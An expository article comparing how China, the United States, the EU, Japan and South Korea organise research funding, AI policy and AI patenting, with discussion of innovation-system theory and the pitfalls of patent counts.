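# National innovation systems and AI invention in China, the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea

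## What a national innovation system is and how invention is counted

A national innovation system is the network of firms, universities, public bodies and rules through which a country creates and spreads new technology. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s, mainly to explain why some countries overtake others, and researchers now use it to compare how countries invent artificial intelligence (AI). *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) uses patent data from 1980 to 2019 and finds that universities file about 23% of AI patents in China but only 2% in the United States, where firms file nearly all the AI patents not filed by individuals. Explaining this difference requires some theory about how institutions shape invention and some care about what patent counts measure.

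### Where the idea comes from

Most accounts of national innovation systems begin with Friedrich List, a German economist who published *The National System of Political Economy* in 1841, when Britain dominated world manufacturing and recommended free trade to its competitors. In *National Economy*, an English extract from the book, List argued that trade policy must suit "the special condition of each people". The British economist Christopher Freeman revived List's ideas in *Technological Infrastructure and International Competitiveness* (1982), which played down List's support for tariffs and stressed what List called "mental capital", the stock of discoveries, skills and improvements that a nation inherits, borrows from abroad and adds to.

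Freeman wanted to know why some countries pull ahead in many industries at once. Prices and wages did not explain it. In the 1960s and 1970s Japan and Germany did better in export markets while their relative costs rose, and Britain lost ground while its costs apparently fell. So Freeman looked to institutions. He argued that Germany had overtaken Britain because it trained engineers systematically, gave them a strong voice in management, and in the 1870s invented the in-house industrial research laboratory, on which its dye makers built their export success. In Japan after 1945, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry prevailed over economists at the Bank of Japan who wanted the country to specialise in textiles and other labour-intensive trades. Freeman called his method "reasoned history", with only fragments of statistics behind it. His account is persuasive, but we cannot tell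 from a few successful countries which of their institutions made the difference.

In *Innovation System Research*, Lundvall considered this paper the first written use of the phrase "national system of innovation", though Freeman said he had learnt it from colleagues at Aalborg University in Denmark, where Lundvall worked. Freeman's 1987 book on Japan brought the concept into the literature. Two edited volumes followed, Lundvall's in 1992 and one by the American economist Richard Nelson in 1993. Nelson's concentrated on the organisations that support research and development (R&D), while Lundvall's also covered the structure of production and a wider set of institutions. Other scholars define innovation systems by sector, region or technology instead of by country. Freeman (1995), in *The 'National System of Innovation' in Historical Perspective*, defended the national version, arguing that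 schools, industrial relations and government policy at home still shape what firms can do, even as their foreign ties grow.

Godin (2010), in *National Innovation System*, argued that no research tradition connects List with the 1980s, and that Freeman's thinking about systems began with his 1974 book, *The Economics of Industrial Innovation*, which owes nothing to List. In that book, Freeman described a "military innovation system" of nuclear, space and defence research and called on governments to steer R&D towards social needs instead. Godin traced the systems approach itself to policy discussions from the early 1960s at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, and before that to American industrialists of the 1910s. If Godin is right, the concept began as an argument for national policy, and researchers who adopt it start with a framework that already includes a role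 for the state.

### What the idea claims

Its central claim is that firms innovate by learning from others, including customers, suppliers, competitors and universities. Lundvall distinguishes learning that starts from science and moves through research to technology from learning that comes from doing, using and interacting. He illustrates the second kind with Adam Smith's story of a boy who tied a string to the valve of a steam engine so that it would open without him. Lundvall complains that policymakers focus on science-based learning and neglect the other kind.

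The theory also holds that institutions reinforce one another. In Freeman's German case, technical colleges supplied engineers, engineers in management took a long view of new technology, and banks supplied industry with capital. A country that copied only the colleges would have gained less from them. This is why the theory interests governments. A survey from CPB, the Dutch bureau for economic policy analysis, treats the state as the central coordinator and stresses that policies need to complement each other.

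Lundvall and Nelson gave firms the leading role. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff, in *The Dynamics of Innovation* (2000), argued that universities could play a larger role as economies came to depend more on knowledge. They called their model of relations between university, industry and government the "triple helix", and distinguished three arrangements. In the statist arrangement, the state encloses universities and industry and directs the relations between them, as in the Soviet Union. In the laissez-faire arrangement, the three spheres are separate, with strong borders between them. In the third, which they thought most countries were trying to reach, the spheres overlap. Academics start companies, firms form alliances with government laboratories and research groups, and the government encourages this without controlling it. They wrote that most observers saw the statist arrangement as a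 failure because it left too little room for initiative from below. Any explanation of China's later rise in AI patenting has to address that judgment.

Lundvall accepts the triple helix as an account of one subsystem, the link from science to innovation, but not of the whole innovation system. On-the-job experience and tacit knowledge still matter, even in industries that draw heavily on science. Such learning seldom results in a patent, so patent counts miss most of it.

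A more general objection is that the approach describes more than it predicts. Charles Edquist, one of its leading proponents, conceded in 1997 that it offers no convincing propositions about stable relations between variables and so is not a formal theory. In *The Activities and Functions of Innovation Systems*, Edquist and Laatsit (2022) saw progress since then but still no general theory, and the one they hope for would explain innovations after the fact without forecasting where the next will appear. For example, an analyst who knows that Chinese universities file many AI patents can credit state coordination, but could have blamed it for stifling them if they had filed few. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff add that it is an empirical question how far a country's institutions form a system at all.

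### Who pays, who does the research, who owns the result

The word "public" can refer to the source of the money, the organisation that does the work or the owner of the invention. For example, a ministry may pay a private firm to develop a robot, or a firm may pay a university to develop one. Strictly, public-sector research is research that universities, government institutes and other state bodies carry out, whoever pays for it. Market-based invention is invention by firms that fund it privately and expect to profit from it. A state-owned enterprise, a company that the state controls, fits neither definition, and Guidetti and colleagues do not give it a separate category.

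In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allowed patents on the results of government-funded research. Before the act, about 26 different agency policies governed such results, and only 5% of government-owned university patents reached the market, according to Yang, Hamdan-Livramento and colleagues in *Measuring Global Patenting of Universities and Public Research Institutes*. Many European countries passed similar laws about a decade later. A university can now own an invention that came from its own work and government money, but the applicant's name on the patent shows only who owns it.

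Even the owner's name may not show where an invention was made. Yang and colleagues point out that a significant share of university inventions do not carry the university's name, because researchers file personally, sometimes with a company of their own in mind, or assign the invention to a firm. If a professor files personally, work done in a state-funded laboratory is counted as an individual's. Individuals file about half of AI patents in both China and the United States, so the statistics could miss a large amount of university work.

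### How a patent becomes a number

A patent gives its owner the right, usually for up to twenty years, to stop others from using an invention in a given territory. The applicant files a description with a patent office, which normally publishes it after eighteen months. The office examines whether the invention is new and not obvious, then grants or refuses the patent. An application therefore shows that someone thought an invention worth protecting, while a grant shows that an examiner also judged it new. In 2024, the United States received 603,194 applications, according to *Patents highlights* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and granted 319,815 patents, according to The Star's *China dominates global patent race with record filings* (2025). China's office received about 1.8 million applications and granted more than 1 million patents that year. Grants lag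 applications by years, so these figures do not give a success rate.

A hypothetical case shows how much a count of inventions depends on the counting rule. Suppose a South Korean firm develops a robot gripper that learns from its mistakes. It files for a patent in Seoul in March 2016, then in Washington and Beijing in February 2017, within the twelve months that international rules allow. The Korean and American offices grant the patent, but the Chinese office refuses it. Later inventors cite the American patent most often.

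| Counting rule | South Korea | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, by filing authority | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grants, by filing authority | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Applications, by applicant country | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Patent families, by applicant country | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First filings, by filing authority | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patent families, by authority of the most-cited filing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The filing authority is the office where the applicant seeks protection. The applicant country is where the applicant lives or has its registered seat. A patent family groups all the filings, in any country, that protect the same invention, so an invention with three filings counts once. Some researchers count only first filings. RISIS, a European research infrastructure, treats first filings as the sign of new knowledge and later ones as technical improvements or extensions into other markets.

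The last row follows the method of Guidetti and colleagues, who assign each family to the country of its most relevant patent, identified mainly by citations. This count by filing authority would assign the gripper to the United States, although Koreans invented it in Korea. Guidetti and colleagues also count by applicant country, which would assign it to Korea. They interpret the count by filing authority as evidence of how attractive a country is to innovators.

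If the firm's engineers had worked in a laboratory in Japan, a count by inventors' country would have credited the gripper to Japan. The OECD's *Indicators of the Internationalisation of Science and Technology* (2009) classes this arrangement as cross-border ownership. The choice of date also matters, since the gripper belongs to 2016 by its first filing but to 2017 by its American and Chinese applications. De Rassenfosse and co-authors warn that such choices can greatly change patent counts.

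Patent counts differ depending on whether applications are grouped by the applicant's country or by the office that receives them. In 2024, applicants from the United States filed 501,831 applications worldwide, according to *China Again World's Top Patent Filer* (2025), a notice from the Chinese patent office, CNIPA. The American office received about 100,000 more than that, because many foreign firms want protection in the American market. Japanese applicants filed 419,132 applications, more than the 306,855 that Japan's office received. South Korean applicants also filed more applications than their country's office received, with 295,722 filed and 246,245 received.

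China's lead over the United States is smaller in international patent applications than in all applications. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, an applicant can file once and then take up to thirty months to decide which countries to pursue. Yang and colleagues note that the cost makes sense only for applicants who want protection in several countries, and that inventions filed at more than one large office are generally more valuable. WIPO reports that applicants from China filed 73,718 international applications in 2025 and those from the United States filed 52,617, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. The ratio for all applications in 2024 was about 3.6 to 1.

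None of these rules distinguishes a breakthrough from a trivial improvement. Forward citations, the citations a patent receives from later patents, are a rough measure of its influence. They favour older patents, which have had more time to be cited, and citation practices differ between patent offices.

Patents also record inventions, not innovations. Freeman, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, distinguished an invention, the idea for a new product or process, from an innovation, its first commercial use. Most inventions are never used commercially. Many firms prefer secrecy to patenting, which requires them to publish the invention. Yang and colleagues observe that firms generally patent to secure the returns on their research, whereas universities patent to attract industrial partners, and that university inventions tend to be further from the market. A patent from a Chinese university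 and one from an American firm may therefore differ in purpose and in how close the invention is to commercial use.

### Other measures

Counts of scientific papers include research that nobody patents, such as much of the basic work on AI methods. They miss work that firms keep secret, and a paper does not show that anyone has used its result. Lists of notable AI models record finished systems that the compilers judge technically advanced, widely used or historically important. These lists favour organisations that can afford to train large models. They leave out models that firms never disclose, as well as the many smaller inventions in sensors, chips and control software that a working robot depends on.

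Robots are usually counted by annual factory installations, which the International Federation of Robotics collects by country. Guidetti and colleagues point out that these figures track the spread of robots but give little information about where the technology originated. If a Chinese car plant installs Japanese robot arms, China's total rises, though the invention may be wholly Japanese. They also note that the figures do not separate machines that follow fixed rules from those with AI functions.

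## How research, firms and policy are organised in the five economies

R&D spending is an input to research, while patents, papers and AI models are outputs. Spending statistics record separately who pays for the work and who carries it out. In 2024 China spent more on R&D than the United States for the first time, $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The European Union spent $612 billion, Japan $234 billion and South Korea $162 billion.

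Those sums are in dollars adjusted for purchasing power, and China's lead depends on how the conversion is done. The OECD (2026) estimates that Chinese R&D spending is 102% of the American total using price comparisons for 2024, 90–95% using those for 2020, and about 50% at market exchange rates. The price comparisons cover the whole economy, not research in particular. A Chinese laboratory pays its engineers Chinese salaries but buys imported chips at world prices, so the purchasing-power figure probably overstates how much computing its budget can buy.

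The totals also cover every field from drugs to cars, so they describe the systems in which people invent AI and only indirectly AI itself. The latest comparable shares by funder and performer are OECD figures for 2022, published in the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2025). The American and European rows of that table contradict the board's later figures and those of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The table therefore appears to swap the headings for government and university performers, and correcting them matters most for China.

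### China

Chinese businesses performed 78% of the country's R&D in 2022 and funded 79%. The government funded 18%, almost the same share as the US government. With the headings corrected, government institutes performed about 15% of Chinese R&D and universities about 8%. In the other four economies, universities do about as much research as government institutes, or more.

China's large institute sector dates from the planned economy. *中国の科学技術イノベーション政策*, a study of Chinese innovation policy by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), describes a centrally directed, Soviet-style system from 1949 to 1977 that concentrated on military and basic research. The sector's largest organisation, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, still runs more than a hundred institutes. Since 1977 the government has pushed institutes towards the market. A legal revision in 2015 strongly encouraged universities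 and institutes to transfer technology and start companies, and JST reports that a 2024 reform tied researchers' evaluation and promotion to commercial results. Cambricon, a designer of AI chips, came out of one of the academy's institutes in 2016.

Several ministries steer China's innovation policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs research programmes, the National Development and Reform Commission draws up plans, and the industry ministry oversees particular sectors. Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy from 2015, named AI and robotics among its key sectors. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in August 2025 it issued the "AI Plus" guidelines, which promote the use of AI across industry, science and public services.

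The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. The Communist Party's leadership promised in October 2025 to "greatly increase" technological self-reliance and to hold manufacturing's share of the economy at a "reasonable" level, according to Bloomberg's *China Deepens Push for Tech Self-Reliance Ahead of US Talks* (2025). The plan calls for R&D spending to grow by at least 7% a year and directs money to national laboratories and major projects, according to Times Higher Education's *China hikes research spending as self-reliance remains priority*. That minimum is below the average growth of 10.5% a year from 2021 to 2024 reported in Xinhua's *China's R&D spending reports steady growth in 2024* (2025). In Euclera's translation, the plan also has a chapter on the "Enhanced Dominant Position of Enterprises" in innovation, which shows that the planners want firms to take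 the leading role.

Most of this money goes to development. Basic research reached a record 7.08% of Chinese R&D in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026). The American share is around 15%, based on the National Science Board's figures for universities.

The best-known Chinese AI developers are private internet companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger firms such as DeepSeek. Alibaba released 11 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, more than any other developer except OpenAI and Google. State-owned enterprises dominate telecoms, energy, banking and rail, where they both develop AI and are large customers for it. R&D statistics count them in the business sector, which carries out 78% of China's R&D, and the OECD figures do not show how much of that share comes from state-owned rather than private companies.

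Chinese companies have gained ground on American ones. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, compared the two countries' corporate R&D in nine advanced sectors, adjusting for the size of each economy. American firms led in eight sectors in 2014 but had lost that lead in four of them by 2024. ITIF expects Chinese firms to keep expanding with government support, though the role of that support is ITIF's interpretation rather than something it measured.

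New firms in China raise money from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies and expect a few successes to pay for many failures. Chinese firms received 12% of the world's venture capital in 2024. Many also use government guidance funds. A ministry, province or city provides the first money, a manager raises more from state companies, banks and private investors, and the fund buys shares in firms in favoured industries. The best-known example is the national semiconductor fund, founded in 2014.

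When a start-up spends a guidance fund's investment on research, the statistics count the spending as funded by business. They treat tax relief in a similar way. Firms that qualify as high-tech enterprises pay a reduced rate of corporate tax. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported more than 500,000 such firms, up 83% since 2020. The government's 18% share is therefore a lower bound on its support. Government shares are also lower bounds in other countries that use tax relief, though none of the other four economies has guidance funds as large as China's.

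The Chinese state also owns or shares in a great deal of computing power. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China by 2025, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia combined and 41 in North America. The count covers large clusters for training advanced models but does not weight them by computing power. Most such capacity worldwide is private.

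### United States

Businesses performed 77% of US R&D in 2024 and funded 75%. The federal government performed 8% but funded 19%, because it pays other organisations to do much of its research. It funded 52% of the R&D that universities performed, but only 5% of the R&D that businesses performed.

Federal money matters most at the early stages of research. In 2024 the federal government paid for 40% of basic research, and business paid for 34%. According to NCSES (2026), the federal office that compiles these data, business performed 32% of basic research, 65% of applied research and 91% of experimental development, the stage closest to a product. Federal agencies paid for 67% of academic research in computer and information science in 2023, the field that produced many of the methods of modern AI. A large American AI company can fund its own laboratory without federal money but still hire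 people trained on federal grants. The National Science Foundation supports half of the graduate students in mathematics and computer science who depend mainly on federal funding.

Several federal agencies fund American research, and no single ministry runs it. Of the $194 billion they committed to R&D in fiscal 2024, the Department of Defense accounted for half and the health department for a quarter, followed by the Department of Energy (9%), NASA (6%) and the National Science Foundation (4%). The defence share overstates the military's role in science, because 87% of the department's R&D in 2023 was experimental development, such as work on new weapons. But the department is also a leading funder of the fields behind AI. That year it committed $2.2 billion to research in computer science and mathematics, 35% of the federal total.

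US federal AI policy in 2025 focused on removing rules and building infrastructure. An executive order in January withdrew earlier AI directives. In July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, along with orders on data centres, exports and government purchasing. In November it launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. The National AI Research Resource, a separate programme, gives academics access to computing they could not otherwise afford.

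Spending on these aims is harder to measure. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024. American businesses reported $65 billion of AI R&D in 2023 alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because federal contracts include purchases of finished systems and a mathematics grant may help AI without being labelled as AI. However, these differences are far too small to explain the gap between federal and business spending.

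The US federal research budget fell by 7.9% after inflation in 2025, according to the OECD, though defence gained relative to other research. NCSES's *R&D Performance within Department of Defense Facilities Increased 16%* (2026) reports that spending in laboratories the federal government owns and operates rose 7% to $52.9 billion in fiscal 2025, with a 16% rise in defence facilities and a 14% fall in civilian ones. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, and Congress rejected most of the cut. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) describes how short-term resolutions funded the foundation for much of the previous budget round, before Congress passed a full-year law.

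Large technology companies dominate the business side of American AI. The OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* (2026), which tracks the biggest corporate R&D spenders through their accounts, prominently features Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, along with chip companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. Nvidia's R&D spending grew by 43% in 2025 and Meta's by more than 30%. The information industry, which includes software publishers, performs 60% of American business R&D in AI. Manufacturers perform another 26%, so American AI extends beyond software and internet firms.

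American start-ups also raise the most venture capital, receiving 60% of the world's $354 billion in 2024. Software companies have taken between 44% and 59% of the American total every year since 2013. Several leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also raised large sums from established technology companies. New AI firms can therefore grow very large on private money, though many of the ideas and people they start with come from universities that the government funds.

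### Europe

In Europe, national governments provide most of the public money for research and run most of the research institutes. The EU adds cross-border programmes, chiefly Horizon Europe, its general research fund.

Universities have a larger role in the EU than in any of the other four economies. They performed 21.4% of the EU's R&D in 2024 and government bodies performed 10.8%, according to Eurostat's *EU spending on R&D exceeded €403 billion in 2024* (2025). Businesses performed 66.5%, the lowest share of the five. The National Science Board's table has no funding shares for the EU, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2018) gives a breakdown for 2015, when Britain was still a member. Business funded 55.3% of R&D that year, governments 31.3% and sources abroad 10.8%. If the balance has not changed much since, European governments fund a larger share of research than the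 Chinese government does.

Eurostat estimates that EU governments budgeted about €130 billion for R&D in 2025, or 0.69% of GDP. That was 2.4% more than in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Total R&D spending has grown slowly, rising 0.4% after inflation in 2024, when Germany's fell 0.4%. The EU's total has dropped from 70% of the American level in 2014 to 60%. Spending also varies widely between countries, with Germany at about 3.1% of GDP and Romania at 0.5%.

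Europe's large research spenders are typically industrial companies. German firms put 34% of their R&D into motor vehicles in 2021, the highest concentration of any advanced economy in the board's comparison. The Fraunhofer institutes, which do applied research on contract, tie public research closely to such firms. Europe also has ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, but it lacks internet companies as large as those in the United States or China. European organisations produced two notable AI models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China.

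The European Commission's main AI initiative is the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. It proposes "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers, and a few much larger "gigafactories" built with private partners. It also covers data, skills and the use of AI in industry. In October 2025 the Commission added the Apply AI Strategy, to speed adoption in key sectors, and a strategy for AI in science. The supercomputing part of the plan builds on the existing EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which was largely responsible for the rise in state-backed AI clusters in Europe and Central Asia from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. The EU also has the most developed AI law of the five economies. Its AI Act banned certain uses from February 2025 and placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025.

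Direct purchases of AI by European governments are small. Stanford HAI traces about $3.7 billion in public contracts from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain, which is now outside the EU. Germany is second with $505 million, 40% of it committed in 2024. The European figures exclude research grants, which the American total includes, so the two are not directly comparable.

European start-ups have less venture capital to draw on. The United States and China together took 72% of the world total in 2024. Public investors fill part of the gap. The European Innovation Council gives grants to young technology firms and buys shares in them, and the European Investment Fund puts money into private venture funds.

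### Japan

Japanese businesses performed 79% of the country's R&D in 2022 and funded 78%. Universities performed about 12% and government institutes 8%. The government funded 15%, the lowest share among the four economies with comparable figures. Judged only by the share of R&D that business funds, Japan is more "market-led" than the United States.

Japan's research and development spending rose 7.9% in fiscal 2024 to a record 23.79 trillion yen, or 3.70% of GDP, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Summary of the results of the 2025 Survey of Research and Development*. Businesses spent 17.43 trillion yen of this, or 73%, a lower share than in the OECD data, which use different definitions.

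Japanese business R&D happens mainly in the laboratories of large, long-established manufacturers. Motor vehicles took 28% of it in 2022. Toyota planned to spend 1.37 trillion yen on R&D in fiscal 2025 (M Report, *Toyota Leads Japan R&D Spending with ¥1.37 Trillion in FY2025*, 2025), about 8% of what all Japanese businesses spent the year before. Dai-ichi Life Research Institute (2025) calculates that makers of transport equipment account for more than 80% of the past decade's growth in Japanese business R&D. The institute links this growth to electric cars and automated driving, and regards the concentration as a weakness because other industries barely raised their spending. Some of the growth must be AI research that is not labelled as such, because automated driving depends on machine perception, but R&D statistics by industry do not show how much.

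Japan plans science policy in five-year periods. The seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan began in 2026. The theme of that year's white paper from the education and science ministry (MEXT, 2026) is "proximity between science and business". MEXT's list of the main programmes for turning research into use includes the Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program, now in its third phase, and Moonshot, which supports research towards long-term goals. National institutes such as RIKEN and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology do much of the public research on AI and robots.

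Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025, and the cabinet adopted the first Basic AI Plan under it that December. The plan aims to raise Japan's low use of AI, starting with government offices, and to develop AI domestically. It emphasises "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines, a field where Japanese manufacturers already have products and data. Separately, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government has named 17 priority fields for investment, with tax relief for firms that invest in them. The defence research budget rose 17.9% after inflation in 2024.

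Japan has long lacked a steady stream of start-ups, and MEXT wants to change that. New firms often depend on large companies as both investors and customers. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, took investment from Toyota and from Fanuc, one of the world's largest robot makers. Such ties give a young firm access to factories and engineers, though they may also steer it towards its investors' existing businesses.

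### South Korea

South Korea spends 5.1% of its GDP on R&D, more than any other OECD member except Israel. Businesses performed 79% of the country's R&D in 2022 and funded 76%. Government institutes and universities performed about 9% each. The government funded 23%, a larger share than in China, Japan or the United States.

A few family-controlled business groups, known as chaebol, dominate the private side of South Korea's innovation system. Samsung, SK, LG and Hyundai each own companies in many industries, so one group may make chips, appliances, batteries and software. Electronics, including semiconductors, accounted for 49% of Korean business R&D in 2022. LG's research arm, LG AI Research, produced four of the country's five notable AI models in 2025. The state-run Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute develops technology for industry, and KAIST, a science university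 under the science ministry, trains many of its engineers.

President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, aims to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers and has created a presidential committee to direct the national AI strategy. A framework law on AI, which combines support for industry with some safety duties, took effect in January 2026. The most distinctive policy is a contest to build Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other applications build on. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, three of them led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the internet company Naver. The state supplies the teams with computing power and data, and drops the weakest after each round.

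In South Korea, officials set the goal and pay part of the cost, while private companies own the models and compete for the support, so the arrangement is hard to call either state-led or market-led. The government also works with foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI lists South Korea among the countries with a partnership under Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme.

Korean start-ups raise money from private venture funds, the business groups and the state. For two decades the government has run a fund of funds, which invests in private venture funds instead of choosing companies itself. A newer national growth fund combines state-guaranteed bonds with private money for AI, chips and other favoured industries. These funds resemble China's guidance funds in form, but local governments play a much smaller part in the Korean ones.

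### Who publishes AI research

The differences in who performs research also appear in scientific papers. Stanford HAI sorted the 2024 AI papers from China, the United States and Europe by type of institution. Universities produced just over half in all three, but the government and industry shares differed. In China, government institutions accounted for about 25% and industry for 18%. In the United States, industry accounted for about 24% and government for no more than 13%. In Europe, neither exceeded about 17%.

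China's 25% fits with its large sector of state institutes, which perform about 15% of all Chinese R&D. The Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed to five of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, as many as Microsoft. Stanford University and Google led with seven each.

Chinese firms appear to have published about 1.8 times as many AI papers as American firms in 2024, even though industry accounts for a larger share of AI papers in the United States. China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers that year and the United States 7.3%, and multiplying each figure by industry's share in that country gives this rough estimate. The index behind these figures covers only papers in English, and 39% of them could not be assigned to any country.

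Papers are also becoming a poorer guide to what firms do. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six in 2024, while its share of notable models rose above 90%. The leading companies have also disclosed less about their models, so they probably publish less of their best work. If American firms withhold more than Chinese firms, whose models are more often open, paper counts understate industry's role especially in the United States.

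### State-led and market-led systems

The Chinese and American governments each funded 18% of their country's R&D in 2022, although writers often call China's system state-led and the American one market-led. In purchasing-power dollars, this was roughly $144 billion in China and $167 billion in the United States. Government funding of R&D was 0.45% of GDP in China, 0.65% in the United States and 1.18% in South Korea.

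The usual labels can be defended on the grounds that the Chinese state also leads by setting targets, owning large companies and banks, and taking stakes in new firms through guidance funds, none of which appears as government-funded research. This fits Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff's definition of the statist arrangement, which is based on who directs the relations between universities and industry. But it changes the meaning of the label from who pays to who directs, and direction is much harder to measure. National plans are weak evidence of it. Stanford HAI treats published AI strategies as signs of intent because they do not show how well governments have carried them out.

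The term "market-led" accurately describes the last stages of American AI development, in which private companies design the products, pay for them and decide what to release. It fits the early stages poorly because the federal government is the largest funder of basic research and pays for most academic computer science.

The table compares the five systems. Performance and funding shares are for 2022, except the EU's funding shares, which are for 2015. The EU figure for government funding relative to GDP comes from 2025 budgets, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

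| | China | United States | European Union | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D in 2024, purchasing-power dollars | $1,028 billion | $1,009 billion | $612 billion | $234 billion | $162 billion |
| R&D as share of GDP, 2024 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Performed by business | 78% | 79% | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Performed by government | 15% | 8% | 11% | 8% | 9% |
| Performed by universities | 8% | 10% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
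| Funded by business | 79% | 70% | 55% | 78% | 76% |
| Funded by government | 18% | 18% | 31% | 15% | 23% |
| Government funding as share of GDP | 0.45% | 0.65% | 0.69% | 0.51% | 1.18% |
| Typical large firms | Internet companies, state-owned enterprises | Technology and chip companies | Carmakers and other industrial firms | Carmakers and other manufacturers | Diversified business groups |
| Main public instruments for AI | Five-year plans, state institutes, AI Plus | Agency grants, defence contracts, Genesis Mission | National budgets, AI Continent Action Plan | Basic AI Plan, national programmes, tax relief | National AI strategy, contest for foundation models |
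| Finance for new firms | Guidance funds, venture capital | Venture capital, large technology companies | Venture capital, public investors | Large companies, venture capital | Business groups, state-backed venture funds |

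## Who files AI patents, and whether the counts can be compared

Chinese applicants received 220,463 AI patents between 2010 and 2023, more than applicants from the other four economies combined. American applicants received 80,371, South Koreans 38,054, Japanese 36,436 and EU applicants 16,689, according to *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), which matched patent records to a database of companies and other organisations. Germany accounts for 42% of the EU total. About 17% of the AI patents had no applicant information, so the true figures are probably higher.

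China took the lead only recently. Among the inventions that Guidetti and colleagues collected up to 2018, American applicants had the largest share, although China was catching up fast. Stanford HAI's list of AI patents, which *Owning the Intelligence* also uses, includes 131,121 grants worldwide in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. China accounted for 74% of the 2024 grants, the United States for 12%, down from 43% in 2015, and Europe for 3%. These shares seem to be counted by patent office rather than by applicant, since the data list the European Patent Office as a separate area.

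South Korea had the most AI patents granted relative to population in 2024, with 14.3 per 100,000 people, twice the Chinese figure. American patents were cited the most, receiving 52% of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010, while Chinese patents received 30%.

| | China | United States | South Korea | Japan | EU or Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted, 2010–2023, by applicant country | 220,463 | 80,371 | 38,054 | 36,436 | 16,689 |
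| AI grants per 100,000 people, 2024 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 1.3 (Germany) |
| Share of all citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | 30% | 52% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Citations received per AI patent, 2010–2023 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Patents still uncited after ten years | 44% | 19% | 42% | 32% | 35% |

The citations per patent are the citation totals in *Owning the Intelligence* divided by its patent counts, and include only citations from within the five economies. The EU has the fewest patents but the second-highest number of citations per patent.

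### Universities, firms and individuals

Guidetti and colleagues break down applicants by type only for China and the United States. Universities account for 22.66% of AI patent families in China and 2.10% in the United States. These shares are probably too low, because the database labels about half of each country's families as the work of individuals. A simple correction is to exclude those families, which leaves 49.52% of the total in China and 52.38% in the United States. The universities' shares then rise to about 46% in China and 4% in the United States.

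| Applicant type | China, all | China, without individuals | United States, all | United States, without individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 24.3% | 49% | 49.2% | 94% |
| Universities | 22.7% | 46% | 2.1% | 4% |
| Government and non-profit bodies | 1.0% | 2% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Universities jointly with such bodies | 1.3% | 3% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Individuals | 50.5% | – | 47.6% | – |

The correction assumes that the individuals' patents belong to universities and companies in the same proportions as the rest. If none belonged to universities, the university share in China would be 23%, and if all did, it would be 73%. The American range is 2% to 50%, and the true share is probably near the bottom. Until 2012, American law required inventors to apply in their own names even when an employer would own the patent, so many of the American "individuals" were probably company engineers.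 Chinese law lets employers apply directly, so the number of individual applicants there is harder to explain. The database may be recording some inventors as applicants.

The 46% figure for Chinese universities is probably too high, based on data in *Owning the Intelligence*. Educational institutions hold 75,658 AI patents worldwide, or 18.3% of the total, though they make up only 2.9% of patent holders. Even if Chinese universities held all of these patents, their share of China's AI patents would be 34%. The share could be higher if universities also hold many of the 9% of patents with no recorded sector. A share between a quarter and a third seems more likely, which is still many times the American share.

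In Europe, educational institutions hold less than 3% of AI patents, and manufacturers hold almost half, about twice their share worldwide. Yet European universities perform 21% of the EU's R&D, while Chinese universities perform about 8% of China's. The amount of research universities do therefore cannot explain how many AI patents they hold. Chinese universities must be much more likely than European ones to patent their work, or to patent it in their own names. Neither Guidetti and colleagues nor *Owning the Intelligence* gives a university share for Japan or South Korea.

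IBM leads the world with 9,138 AI patents from 2010 to 2023, followed by Tencent with 4,580. Baidu has more than Tencent, with 6,312, but they are split between two companies that the ranking lists separately. Six Chinese universities are in the top 20, led by Zhejiang University with 2,725 patents. No other country has a university in the top 20. State Grid, China's state-owned electricity network, has 2,075 patents. The Japanese and South Korean patent holders in the top 20 are all large companies: NEC, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric and Samsung. The highest-ranked European holder is Philips, in 60th place.

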